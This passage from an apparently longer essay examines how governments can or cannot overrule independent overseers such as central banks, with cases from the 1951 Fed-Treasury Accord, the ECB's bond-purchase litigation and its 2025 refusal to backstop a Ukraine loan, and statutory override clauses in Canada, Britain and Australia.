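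Truman could have asked Congress to overrule the Fed, but he was too weak politically to win. A lending scandal had damaged him, and in April he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, which lost him much of his remaining support. Hetzel and Leach think he dropped the matter for this reason. The Fed's independence in 1951 rested on an ordinary law, and Eccles told his colleagues that Congress could change the rules if it disliked what they did.

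### The arithmetic of fiscal dominance

Economists usually explain fiscal dominance with a model from Sargent and Wallace (1981), in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*. The model shows that a central bank may be unable to control inflation if the government fixes its deficits first, even if nobody gives the bank an order. A simple version measures everything as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year:

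bₜ = [(1 + r) / (1 + g)] × bₜ₋₁ + d − s

- bₜ is government debt held by the public at the end of this year, and bₜ₋₁ is the same debt a year earlier.
- r is the real interest rate on the debt, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation.
- g is the growth rate of the economy, also after inflation.
- d is the primary deficit, which is government spending minus taxes, leaving out interest payments.
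- s is the money the central bank creates during the year to pay for government spending.

Interest increases the debt, and economic growth shrinks it relative to GDP. The government borrows to cover any deficit that new money does not pay for. Sargent and Wallace add that the public will hold only a limited amount of debt, so bₜ cannot rise past that limit.

Suppose a country reaches the limit with debt of 100 percent of GDP. The real interest rate is 4 percent, growth is 2 percent and the primary deficit is 3 percent of GDP. Without new money, the debt would rise to (1.04 / 1.02) × 100 + 3, or 104.96 percent of GDP. To hold it at 100, the central bank has to create money worth 4.96 percent of GDP every year.

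The inflation this causes depends on how much money people are willing to hold. If they hold money worth 20 percent of GDP, this year's new money makes up 4.96 of those 20 points and last year's money makes up the other 15.04, so the stock of money has grown by a third (20 / 15.04 = 1.33). The economy grows by 2 percent, so prices rise by about 30 percent a year. If people hold money worth only 10 percent of GDP, the same deficit requires inflation of about 95 percent. Actual inflation would probably be higher in both cases, because people hold less money when it is losing value quickly.

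The "unpleasant" in the title refers to what happens if the central bank resists for a while and then gives in. Suppose the public would have accepted more debt after all, and the bank creates no money for ten years while the deficits continue. If debt reaches 154 percent of GDP and that is the new limit, the bank then has to create money worth 6 percent of GDP a year, and inflation is about 40 percent instead of 30. The bank's resistance made later inflation worse because the government kept borrowing and now has more interest to pay.

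A central bank can also help the government by keeping the real interest rate, r, low, as the Fed did. Hall and Sargent calculate that holders of US government debt lost an average of 1.4 percent a year after inflation in the years following the Second World War. If r were minus 1.4 percent, the debt in the example would shrink by about 3.3 percent of GDP each year, more than enough to cover the primary deficit without creating any money. Bondholders would then be paying for the government's spending, an arrangement that looks much less like an override than printing money does.

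The result depends on who commits first. Buiter, in *Comment on T.J. Sargent and N. Wallace*, notes that the government does so in the model, so the central bank has to accept its deficits as given. If the bank could commit first to a fixed amount of money, the government would have to raise taxes, cut spending or default. The equation holds either way and doesn't determine which side will give in. The mathematics has held up in later work. Werning (2024), in *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"*, reworked the model with the central bank setting interest rates instead of the quantity of money, and found a variant that strengthens the original conclusions.

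The contest resembles a game of chicken, with each side hoping the other will yield. A law that bans ministers from instructing the central bank does not settle it, since ministers can still run deficits and leave the bank to deal with them. Each side wants to act first, in a way that is hard to reverse. Snyder tried to do this in August 1950, when he announced his bond sale before the Fed could act, and again with his speech in January 1951. The Fed did it in February 1951, when it named the day its support would end.

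The Fed's position was also unusually easy because the government did not need new money to pay for the Korean War. Congress had raised taxes sharply in September 1950 and again in January, and Eccles told the committee that the Treasury had been running a surplus throughout, so d in the equation was negative. Truman wanted to protect bondholders and insure against a wider war. Even Sproul accepted in January 1951 that large future deficits might make a peg necessary, though he wanted it at a higher rate. The Accord is good evidence that a central bank can refuse a president during a war the country is paying for with taxes. It is much weaker evidence about a war like World War II, when military spending took about 40 percent of national output.

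### Evidence from other wars

Hall and Sargent estimated how the United States paid for eight wars. They took the government's average taxes, borrowing and money creation before each war as a baseline, and counted everything above it as the war's financing. Four of their results are below. The rest of each war's cost was covered by economic growth, by inflation that reduced the value of old debt, and by items they could not explain.

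| War | Taxes | Borrowing from private investors | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil War (Union side) | 6.8% | 59.6% | 19.6% |
| First World War, from April 1917 | 20.8% | 74.6% | 7.0% |
| Second World War, from December 1941 | 30.2% | 46.0% | 10.1% |
| Korean War | 36.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |

Taxes paid for a larger share of each successive war, which should have reduced the pressure on the central bank. Yet new money appears to have paid for a larger share of the Korean War (17 percent), during which the Fed stopped pegging interest rates, than of the Second World War, when the peg was in force. Most of this discrepancy comes from how Hall and Sargent measure war finance. They compare the Korean War with the years just before it, when the government was running surpluses and paying off debt, and they count the end of those repayments as borrowing. Other economists conclude that taxes paid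 for the entire war, because the government's debt hardly changed. The Korean War also cost much less, about 15 percent of one year's GDP against 118 percent for the Second World War, so 17 percent of its cost was a far smaller amount of money.

The definition of money matters just as much. In their chapter on the pandemic, which they treat as a kind of war, Hall and Sargent find that new money paid for 91.7 percent of US emergency spending in 2020 and 2021. The figure drops to 18.5 percent if bank reserves, on which the Fed now pays interest, are counted as debt. Their later paper, *Fiscal Consequences of the US War on COVID* (Hall and Sargent, 2025), compares the aftermath with that of four earlier wars. It finds that taxes rose permanently as a share of GDP after the wars but had not risen after the pandemic, although some of the extra spending continued. In the equation, d has stayed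 higher, which makes a future conflict between the Treasury and the Fed more likely.

Most cross-country evidence covers an earlier period. *Central Banks at War* (Poast 2015) examines whether having a central bank lowered governments' borrowing costs between 1816 and 1914. Poast argues that it should. Lenders worry that a government at war will not repay them, and a single unpaid lender can do little about it. But if a central bank is the only institution that buys debt directly from the government and resells it, a government that defaults loses all its credit at once. Investors know this and accept a lower interest rate.

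Poast measured borrowing costs by the spread, the gap between the interest rate on a country's bonds and the rate on British bonds, which investors considered the safest. He used 1,449 observations, each covering one country in one year, and controlled for factors such as past defaults, tax rates and the gold standard. Having a central bank made no detectable difference to the spread in peacetime, but during wars between states it lowered the spread by 0.24 percentage points, or 26 percent, from an average of 0.92.

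That estimate is among the largest from nine statistical models. The other seven that account for the previous year's spread suggest an immediate reduction of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. All nine show a reduction. A bigger problem is that few countries gained or lost a central bank in Poast's data, and only Spain and the United States provide much variation. He is therefore mostly comparing countries that had central banks with countries that did not, and lenders may have trusted the first group more for other reasons. The result held when he removed important countries one at a time, but this cannot rule out some other difference that all the countries with central banks shared.

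The influence of foreign help is also hard to separate from that of the central bank. *Governments and Global Credit Markets*, an NBER summary of research on two centuries of lending between governments, reports that official loans and grants to wartime allies were about 175 percent higher than those to non-allies. A government with generous allies needs less financing from its own central bank, so foreign help may partly explain why a central bank keeps its independence through a war.

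None of these studies can show whether a central bank cooperated willingly or was forced to. Poast recorded whether a country had a central bank, and Hall and Sargent recorded where the money came from. A central bank that lends because it supports the war produces the same figures as one that lends because a minister has threatened it. Meeting records can help, but only if the bank's officials came to disagree with the government and wrote that down, as Fed officials did in 1950.

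Poast's argument may also explain why governments rarely abolish central banks. He lists 46 founded before 1930, of which 33 still existed when he wrote. The Bank of England's charter tended to come up for renewal while Britain was fighting France and needed to borrow. President Andrew Jackson let the Second Bank of the United States die in 1836, when the federal government had just paid off its debt and had no major war to finance. Usefulness in war may thus protect a central bank from abolition, but a government that keeps the bank for its loans has little reason to let it refuse to lend.

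## The European Central Bank's treaty protection and its tests

The European Central Bank (ECB) has set interest rates for the euro countries since 1999. It has stronger legal protection than the Bundesbank or the Federal Reserve because no single parliament can change the treaties that govern it.

### What the treaties protect

The ban on instructions is in Article 130 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two main treaties. The ECB, the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies may not seek or take instructions from any government or EU institution. The governments promise in turn not to try to influence them.

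Article 123 of the same treaty (2016) bans monetary financing. Central banks may not give public authorities an overdraft or "any other type of credit facility", or buy debt directly from them. The word "directly" leaves a large opening, because a central bank can still buy government bonds from investors who already own them.

The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), a protocol with the same legal force as the treaties, sets how long central bankers serve and how they can be removed. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so the hope of reappointment cannot influence them. Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can remove a member, and only at the bank's request. The governors of national central banks serve at least five years. Their own countries can dismiss them for serious misconduct or if they no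 longer meet the conditions for the job, but the governor or the ECB can challenge the decision before the Court.

These governors sit with the Executive Board on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. The council has 21 votes, six for the board and 15 that rotate among the governors, so a government that installed an obedient governor would gain at most one vote. The protections cover all five routes of override to some degree:

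| Route | What stands in the way | What governments can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the people | Long terms, and a court that reviews dismissals | Choose a more compliant successor when a term ends |
| Changing the law | Every member state must approve a treaty change | Amend some technical articles of the Statute by ordinary EU legislation |
| Going round the bank | National central banks must follow the ECB's instructions | Borrow from investors, or set general guidelines for exchange-rate policy |
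| Using an exemption | Articles 123 and 130 have no exception for war or emergencies | Ask the bank to read the articles loosely |
| Withholding information, money or a quorum | The bank has its own capital and income, collects its own statistics and can call a second meeting that needs no quorum | Delay appointments |

Changing Article 123 or 130 requires all 27 member states to agree on a new text and then approve it under their own constitutions, which in some countries can mean a referendum. Leaders can use a shorter procedure for this part of the treaty, but it still requires unanimity and every state's approval. They used it in 2011 to add two sentences that allowed euro countries to set up a permanent rescue fund. Although all the leaders supported the change, it did not come into force until May 2013.

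The Statute has an easier amendment route for some of its articles, including the one on the bank's market operations. That route does not cover the articles on instructions, terms, dismissal and monetary financing.

### Investigation and dismissal

The first court test concerned fraud investigations. In 1999 the EU gave its new anti-fraud office, OLAF, the power to investigate inside EU bodies. The ECB decided that only its own staff would carry out such investigations at the bank, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, sued. In case C-11/00, the court had to decide whether the bank's independence exempted it from this kind of law.

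The European Central Bank's independence does not exempt it from every other rule of EU law, according to the Court of Justice's *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank* (2003). The judges held that the bank is independent so that it can carry out the tasks the treaty gives it. The bank had failed to explain how investigators from OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, would interfere with those tasks. It accepted the ruling within three weeks. In *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003), the bank promised to adapt its rules and noted that the Court had left room to keep sensitive information confidential.

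Governments can also use an investigation to remove someone, a possibility the Court of Justice had to address in 2019. Latvia's anti-corruption office suspected Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, of taking bribes. In February 2018 it banned him from performing his duties while it investigated. He and the ECB each brought a case to the Court (C-202/18 and C-238/18). These were the first cases it had heard under the Statute's dismissal rule.

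The judges first held that a temporary ban counted as removal from office, because otherwise a government could keep a troublesome governor out indefinitely without formally dismissing him. Latvia therefore had to produce sufficient indications of serious misconduct, though it did not have to prove a crime. It sent no evidence of bribery with its written arguments, and the supporting documents that the president of the Court requested at the hearing contained none either. The Court annulled the ban (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court annulls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). EU judges normally leave it to national courts to strike down national decisions, so this is an unusually strong protection.

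A Latvian court later found Rimšēvičs guilty and sentenced him to six years in prison in December 2023, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). An appeal court upheld the sentence in September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). He denies the charges. His conviction does not contradict the Court of Justice's judgment, since that court never ruled on his guilt. But a rule that stops a government from suspending a governor without evidence will sometimes protect a governor who deserved suspension. The Court of Justice's judgment also came a year after the ban, which is a long time if the government only needs to win one vote.

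### The fight over bond purchases

The hardest cases were about Article 123. In 2012 investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds, partly because they feared the euro would break up. The ECB announced a program called Outright Monetary Transactions, under which it would buy the bonds of euro countries that had accepted the conditions of a rescue, with no limit set in advance. The announcement calmed investors enough that the ECB never bought any bonds under the program.

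Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others challenged the program in Germany's Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether it was really economic policy, which the treaty leaves to governments, and whether it evaded the ban on monetary financing. In June 2015 the Court of Justice approved the program in *Gauweiler* (C-62/14), with conditions. Investors who buy a new bond from a government must not be certain that the ECB will then buy it from them, because they would be acting as middlemen for the bank. The ECB therefore has to wait after a bond is issued before buying it, and must not announce exactly what it will buy. The German court accepted the ruling a year later.

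*Weiss* (C-493/17) raised the same questions about a program under which the bank did buy bonds. Inflation was close to zero in early 2015, well below the ECB's target, so the bank started buying government debt to push inflation up. By late 2019 the program held about €2.1 trillion. The Court of Justice upheld it in December 2018, pointing to safeguards such as a rule that the central banks could normally hold no more than a third of a bond issue. The central banks also divided their purchases by each country's share of the ECB's capital rather than by which government needed the money.

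This time the German court refused to follow the Court of Justice. On 5 May 2020 it ruled by seven votes to one that the ECB had exceeded its powers, and that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own by approving the program with so little scrutiny. The German judges found no breach of Article 123, but they objected that nobody had shown that the program's benefits outweighed its effects on savers, house prices and government budgets. They ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB supplied an assessment showing that they did.

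The ruling conflicted with the Bundesbank's duty under the Statute to follow the ECB's instructions. The ECB answers to the Court of Justice and did not want to appear to take orders from a German court. The Governing Council discussed the program's benefits and drawbacks at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases.

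The Constitutional Court rejected requests for further enforcement in 2021. That June, the Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany over the court's earlier ruling. It closed them in December after the German government formally recognized that EU law takes priority. The German court has not withdrawn its claim that it can declare EU acts invalid in Germany. The dispute changed how the ECB explained its purchases but did not stop them.

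### The refusal to back a loan to Ukraine

The late 2025 case, unlike the earlier ones, involved a government request for money to meet a military threat. Ukraine was running out of cash, and European leaders had promised to cover its needs for the next two years. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Of this, €193 billion was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*. The Commission wanted to use this money to lend Ukraine €140 billion, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations.

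The Irish Times' *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan* (2025), a Financial Times report, explains why the ECB became involved. With a detail from IEP Bocconi's *The Legal and Financial Implications of the New Ukraine Loan Scheme* added, the problem was as follows:

1. Euroclear lends the Russian money to the EU, which lends it to Ukraine. Russia keeps its claim on Euroclear.
2. The freeze depends on sanctions that all member states have to renew every six months. Hungary had argued against renewal, and a peace deal between Washington and Moscow might also end them.
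3. If the sanctions lapse, Russia can ask for its money back at once, and Euroclear does not have it.
4. The member states have guaranteed the loan, but they cannot raise that much cash in a few days.

Commission officials therefore asked whether the ECB could act as lender of last resort to Euroclear Bank, Euroclear's lending arm, to keep it from running out of cash. ECB officials told them this was impossible. According to people briefed on the talks, the ECB's internal analysis concluded that the ECB would be covering member states' obligations, which amounted to funding governments directly. In public the ECB said the idea "would likely violate EU treaty law prohibiting monetary financing".

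Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, defended this in the European Parliament on 3 December. She said the bank could not replace member states' commitments or monetize their obligations without violating Article 123 (LaPresse, 2025). She disliked the word "refusal" and told members, "We are not refusing, we are playing by the rules" (Bonini, 2025, *Lagarde clarifies on Russian assets*).

The legal point is less obvious than she suggested. Euroclear Bank is not a government, and central banks routinely lend to banks that are short of cash. The ECB had to look past the form of the loan to its effect, which was to pay a bill that governments had promised to pay. The reasoning in *Gauweiler* supports this interpretation, since a standing promise to provide the money would have given governments the kind of certainty that the Court of Justice had ruled out. But the ECB's statement included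 the word "likely", and no court has decided the question. The ECB also published no formal opinion on the loan at the time. None appears in its list of opinions adopted between 25 November and 18 December (ECB, 2025).

The Commission looked for another source of emergency cash and on 3 December proposed a bigger version of the plan, worth up to €210 billion, according to PISM's *Time for the EU to Decide on the Future of Frozen Russian Assets*. Lagarde was friendlier to this version, calling it "the closest I have seen" to one that complied with international law, as quoted in Espreso's *EU Central Bank chief softens stance on Ukraine reparations loan* (2025). On 12 December the member states used an emergency clause, Article 122, to prohibit transfers of the Russian assets. That clause needs only a qualified majority, so Hungary could no longer unfreeze the money by voting against renewal.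 The governments had no similar clause to use against the ECB.

Belgium still objected. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, had called the plan "fundamentally wrong" and wanted unconditional guarantees from every other member state. On 18 December the European Council (2025), the meeting of EU leaders, chose to borrow the money instead:

- The EU would borrow €90 billion from investors and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027.
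- The security would be the EU's budget headroom, the difference between what it may collect from its members and what it plans to spend.
- The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia would not have to contribute to the guarantee.

A separate European Council text, which 25 leaders supported, added that Ukraine would repay the loan only after receiving reparations and that the EU kept the right to use the Russian assets for repayment. The loan covers two thirds of Ukraine's need for outside finance over the two years, according to OSW's *A bitter compromise over EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025). In a letter to members of the European Parliament, the ECB (2026) put the loan at about 0.5 percent of EU GDP and the interest at about €3 billion a year from 2028.

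The ECB held to its refusal, and Article 123 probably made that easier. When Truman appealed to the emergency in 1951, McCabe had to answer with an argument about economic stability, which a president could dispute. Lagarde could cite the article's ban, which she had no power to waive, so European leaders had little to gain by pressuring her personally.

The ECB's refusal was also fairly easy for governments to accept. The EU was not itself at war, it could borrow easily, and the sum was small for an economy of its size. Belgium might have blocked the original plan even if the ECB had agreed to help. The case is good evidence that a treaty can protect a central bank when governments have another way to pay, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if investors would not lend. By September 2026 leaders were again debating whether to use the Russian assets, this time with an EU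 custodian to hold the money, according to Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026).

### Were the bond purchases fiscal dominance?

A critic could reply that the ECB had little need to lend to governments directly, because it had already financed them on a far larger scale by buying their bonds from investors. It began a second large purchase program during the pandemic, and by mid-2022 its programs held nearly €5 trillion of securities, most of them government debt. An investor could buy a bond from the Italian treasury and sell it to the ECB some weeks later, and the government paid less interest than it would have otherwise. In the debt equation, it makes little difference whether the new money reaches the government directly or through an investor.

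The ECB's defence is that buying bonds was part of its job. Inflation was below 2 percent for most of the time between 2013 and mid-2021, so the purchases helped the bank meet its target as well as helping governments. We therefore can't tell from the purchases alone whether the bank was following its mandate or protecting government budgets. To distinguish the two, we need a period when stable prices required higher interest rates but governments needed lower ones.

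Inflation in the euro area reached 10.6 percent in October 2022. The ECB had stopped adding to its bond holdings by then, and between July 2022 and September 2023 it raised its deposit rate from minus 0.5 percent to 4 percent. It did this even though higher rates would make borrowing more expensive for Italy's government, which owed more than 130 percent of GDP. In 1947 the Fed faced a similar conflict between controlling inflation and limiting government borrowing costs, and it kept its ceiling on long-term rates.

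The critics still have some evidence. The ECB did not raise rates until inflation had passed 8 percent, and that same day it announced a new tool for buying the bonds of countries whose borrowing costs rose for reasons it considered unwarranted. Worry about Italy may have caused the delay, but so may bad forecasts, since the Fed also started late without that worry. The strong version of the objection, that governments set their deficits and the ECB pays for them, does not fit what happened after July 2022. A weaker version, that heavy government debt makes the bank slower to act, is harder to dismiss.

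### What entrenchment costs

An entrenched body can correct its own policy mistakes. The ECB raised interest rates twice in 2011, in the middle of a debt crisis, and reversed both increases before the end of the year under a new president, Mario Draghi. Mistakes in the treaty are much harder to fix. The treaty gave no one responsibility for lending to a government whose creditors panic. When creditors did panic, the ECB had to find an answer within the existing text, and courts took almost four years to settle whether that answer was legal.

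Entrenchment did not prevent change in that case, but it moved the decision from parliaments to central bankers and judges. This weakens the democratic case for such strong protection. Someone who thinks the ECB should give jobs the same weight as stable prices cannot get that by winning elections in even 26 of the 27 member states, because all of them must agree to change the treaty.

Governments also rarely have the chance to write such a protection. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models, has no such protection and is part of the Commission. The ECB's founders negotiated the Maastricht Treaty in 1991, a year after German reunification. The Bundesbank was in effect setting interest rates for much of western Europe, and France wanted a say in those decisions. Germany would give up its currency only for a bank at least as independent as the Bundesbank. Even so, French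 voters approved the treaty with only 51 percent in favor, and Danish voters rejected it in June 1992. The Danes accepted it the following year, after Denmark won the right to stay out of the euro, and the country still uses the krone.

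## Laws that say when a government may overrule an overseer

The EU treaties leave governments no lawful way to overrule the ECB. In Canada, Britain and Australia, ministers may overrule the central bank on interest rates if they follow a procedure written into law. No government has yet used any of the three procedures.

### The Coyne affair

Canada wrote its procedure after a dispute that damaged everyone involved. In the late 1950s James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, tightened credit because he saw signs of rising inflation. *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* (Chant, 2022), a study for the free-market Fraser Institute, describes the backlash. Earlier finance ministers had accepted that the government was ultimately responsible for monetary policy, and that a governor who disagreed with it had to resign. The Conservative government now denied that it was responsible,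 while the opposition tried to hold it accountable. Coyne worsened the dispute by giving eight public speeches, some of which attacked the government's deficits.

The law gave ministers no way to change the bank's policy while Coyne remained in office, so they tried to remove him. He held office during "good behaviour", as senior judges do, so they had to find fault with his conduct. They objected to his pension, which the bank's directors had more than doubled at a meeting in February 1960. A senior finance official had attended that meeting, and the government had raised no objection for over a year.

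On 30 May 1961 the government asked Coyne to resign. When he refused, it introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill easily, but the Liberals controlled the Senate, which let Coyne defend himself before a committee. In *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada* (Coyne, 1961), he told the senators that the main questions in the dispute were when a governor should resign and what counts as a lack of good behaviour. Three days later the committee found that he "did not misconduct himself in office", a verdict he quoted in *Statement by J. E. Coyne* (1961). The Senate adopted the finding the same afternoon, and Coyne then resigned.

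The government may have had a reasonable complaint about interest rates. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2010) reconstructed the figures that officials had at the time and estimated how the bank responded to them. It judged the case against Coyne "not proven", but found a brief period in which monetary policy was too tight. The only way ministers found to act on their complaint was to attack Coyne's pension.

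Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, wanted to settle who was responsible for monetary policy. In *Statement by Louis Rasminsky, Governor of the Bank of Canada* (1961), he said that the bank runs monetary policy in the ordinary course, but that a government that disapproves of the policy has the right and the duty to direct the bank. He also proposed a procedure for issuing such a directive, which Parliament enacted in 1967.

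### Three override clauses

The Canadian procedure is now in section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). The British one is in section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, within the UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), and the Australian one is in section 11 of the Parliament of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (1959).

| | Canada | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
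| Trigger | A disagreement over monetary policy that consultation has not resolved | The Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | A disagreement over whether the bank's policy best serves the Australian people |
| Who must sign | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The governor-general, on the advice of ministers |
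| What Parliament or the public sees | The directive, published at once and laid before Parliament within 15 days | The order, laid before Parliament | The order, the government's reasons and the bank's reasons, within 15 sitting days |
| When it lapses | On a date stated in the directive | After 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case | No fixed date |
| Ever used? | No | No | No |

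Only Britain requires an emergency and a vote in Parliament. Australia sets the weakest condition for an override and no expiry date, but it is the only one of the three that guarantees the central bank a public reply. The Australian government must also formally accept responsibility for the policy it imposes, so it can't disown the results as Canadian ministers tried to do.

Britain's 28-day limit excludes any period when either House is away for more than four days, so an order made just before the summer break could run for much longer without a vote. Nothing in the section prevents the Treasury from issuing a new order when the old one expires, but both Houses would have to approve each new order, and governments often lack a majority in the House of Lords.

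Britain also has an older and much broader power. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), by the lawyers Michael Salib and Christina Skinner, traces it to the 1946 Act that nationalized the Bank of England. (Salib worked for the bank but wrote in a personal capacity.) The Treasury could give the bank any direction it thought necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor, and did not have to tell anyone else. Hugh Dalton, the finance minister, expected to publish most directions but wanted to be able to keep one secret in "a state of war". No government is known to have used this power either. The 1998 Act removed monetary policy from the power and created section 19 instead.

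During the debates on the 1998 Act, members of Parliament asked a Treasury minister which events of the previous 25 years would have counted as extreme. She thought that the 1992 currency crisis, when Britain was forced out of Europe's exchange rate system, would not have qualified, but that the Gulf War might have, because of its effect on oil supplies. Her answer is not binding, and according to an expert quoted in MNI's *Banks Helpless Against Any BOE Reserve Change*, no court has ever ruled on what "extreme economic circumstances" means. Because the Treasury only has to be "satisfied" that they exist, Salib and Skinner expect judges to be reluctant to overrule its judgment.

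### Australia's attempt at repeal

In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the override. The reviewers thought the power was unnecessary, since no government had ever used it, and that a government could still threaten to use it. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, accepted the advice, and the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (2023) would have removed the government's power over interest rates.

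The best case for keeping the clause is in the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*. The report is partisan, but it quotes people who had worked under the clause. Ian Macfarlane, governor from 1996 to 2006, testified that senior officials at the bank were always aware of it and often discussed it. He thought it discouraged ministers from meddling in monthly decisions because the lawful way to interfere was so public. He wanted to keep it for a conflict like the one in the early 1930s, when the bank's predecessor refused to finance a Labor government's spending during the Depression.

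Macfarlane and Peter Costello, a former treasurer, also warned that without it, Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a new law, and that a law rushed through in a crisis might leave out the old requirement to publish both sides' reasons. One of the reviewers replied that a decision this serious should belong to Parliament rather than to ministers. Michele Bullock, the governor at the time, called herself "agnostic".

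The bill stalled until the Greens, a small left-wing party, offered their votes in November 2024. They had wanted Chalmers to order an immediate cut in interest rates, but he refused and they settled for keeping the override, according to InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*. The government had already offered that concession to the main opposition party, as InDaily Queensland's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reported. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) left the dispute procedure in place. Under the amended law, members of the interest-rate board are "not subject to direction from anyone", including the government, but this is subject to the rest of the Act, including the override.

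The Greens' demand partly supports the reviewers, because the clause gave a party something to campaign for. Britain's experience suggests that the wording of a power affects how often politicians call for its use. Salib and Skinner found that members of Parliament repeatedly asked the Treasury to use the broad 1946 power, once to get the Queen's portrait onto banknotes before her coronation, but rarely made such requests about the narrower powers. A minister with a narrow power can truthfully answer that the decision belongs to the bank.

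### Why nobody has used them

An override clause that nobody has used may have deterred ministers from interfering. It may also be irrelevant if they can get what they want through private pressure.

The United States provides some evidence for the deterrence explanation. It has no formal procedure for overruling the Federal Reserve on interest rates, and presidents have often pressured the Fed's chairmen instead. Skinner and Salib quote President Lyndon Johnson complaining to Fed chairman William McChesney Martin that "my boys are dying in Vietnam" while the Fed refused to print the money he needed. They suggest that a narrow and public override might protect a central bank better than no override, because it gives a frustrated government a lawful procedure and makes other pressure look improper.

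Two countries are too few to prove this, and Britain's override powers did not stop private pressure there. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, clashed with the government over how to respond. His first term was about to end, and the prime minister agreed to reappoint him only "with some reluctance". Parliament later removed the possibility of pressure over reappointment by giving governors a single eight-year term. In Canada, a former governor has hinted that a government considered issuing a directive at least once, according to Chant, so the threat of one may have had some influence in private.

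A central bank may also give way just enough to avoid an override. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann built a model in which a government can overrule the bank but suffers politically if it does. If the bank wants an interest rate of 5 percent and the government wants 2, the two sides are three points apart. To avoid a public fight, ministers would accept a rate up to two points higher than they want. If the bank insists on 5 percent, they overrule it and set 2. A bank that understands this chooses 4, so the override clause lowers the rate by a point without being used. When the two sides are less than two points apart, the bank can set the rate it wants.

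To tell these explanations apart, we need cases in which the bank refused and ministers considered using the clause but decided against it. One such case arose in Britain in 2008, when the finance minister, Alistair Darling, asked his officials whether he could use the 1946 power to direct the Bank of England's emergency lending. They said it might be legal, but he decided that a public row with the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, would be disastrous in the middle of a crisis. Others called the power a "nuclear option". Darling would not have had to publish anything under the 1946 Act, but he held back because he expected the news to get out anyway.

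Parliament thought the government should have had a more usable option, and in 2012 it added a narrower power for crises that put public money at risk. Ministers are also more likely to use a power if using it won't cause a panic. Section 19 remained unused throughout the crisis, as a Treasury minister confirmed in UKPOL's *Lord Barnett* (2014). More recently, City AM's *Reform UK* reported that the party's deputy leader wanted ministers to have a greater say in the bank's decisions. Section 19 would not give ministers a regular say, so that would require a change in the law.

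### Ukraine's war bonds

None of these clauses has been tested in a major war, but a legal limit on Ukraine's central bank has. The National Bank of Ukraine normally may not buy debt directly from the government. After Russia invaded in February 2022, parliament lifted that ban for as long as martial law lasts, and the bank bought about 400 billion hryvnias (roughly $12 billion) of war bonds that year.

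The bank bought most heavily in the first months, when tax revenue had fallen sharply and foreign aid was arriving slowly. In June it raised its main interest rate from 10 to 25 percent. The finance ministry kept offering investors much less than that on new bonds, so few wanted to buy, and the bank had to cover more of the deficit. From July the bank limited its purchases to about 30 billion hryvnias a month. It bought none in 2023, although the war continued and martial law would have allowed it to. Ukraine also promised the International Monetary Fund, which approved a $15.6 billion loan in March 2023, that it would avoid this kind of financing. Inflation fell from 26.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 5.1 percent a year later.

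The bank had agreed to buy the bonds, so the government did not overrule it. The case shows that a central bank can finance a war openly and stop before the war ends, whereas the Fed's peg continued for more than five years after the Second World War. But foreign governments and lenders provided Ukraine with more than $40 billion in 2023, replacing the money the central bank had been creating. Without that aid, a promise to stop would have been much harder to keep.

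### National-security exemptions in American law

Central bank clauses deal with one national policy, but in regulatory law a government usually wants an exception for a particular project, factory or investigation. Congress has written several clauses that allow such exceptions for national security.

The most carefully designed of these laws covers the Pentagon's inspector general. Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, investigate waste and misconduct, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that needs access to certain sensitive material, such as war plans or intelligence, if the secretary determines that this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then tell the responsible committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must send them reasons within another 30. Because the inspector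 general gives the first notice, the secretary can't hide the override from Congress by not reporting it.

Pete Hegseth did not use this power in 2025, when the office investigated him for sharing plans for air strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. If he had, he would have had to explain himself to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who had asked for the inquiry. Before the report came out, he complained that the inspector general's process was being used as a weapon and ordered changes to how the office handles complaints. The report, released in December, found that he had broken Pentagon rules and created a risk to the operation.

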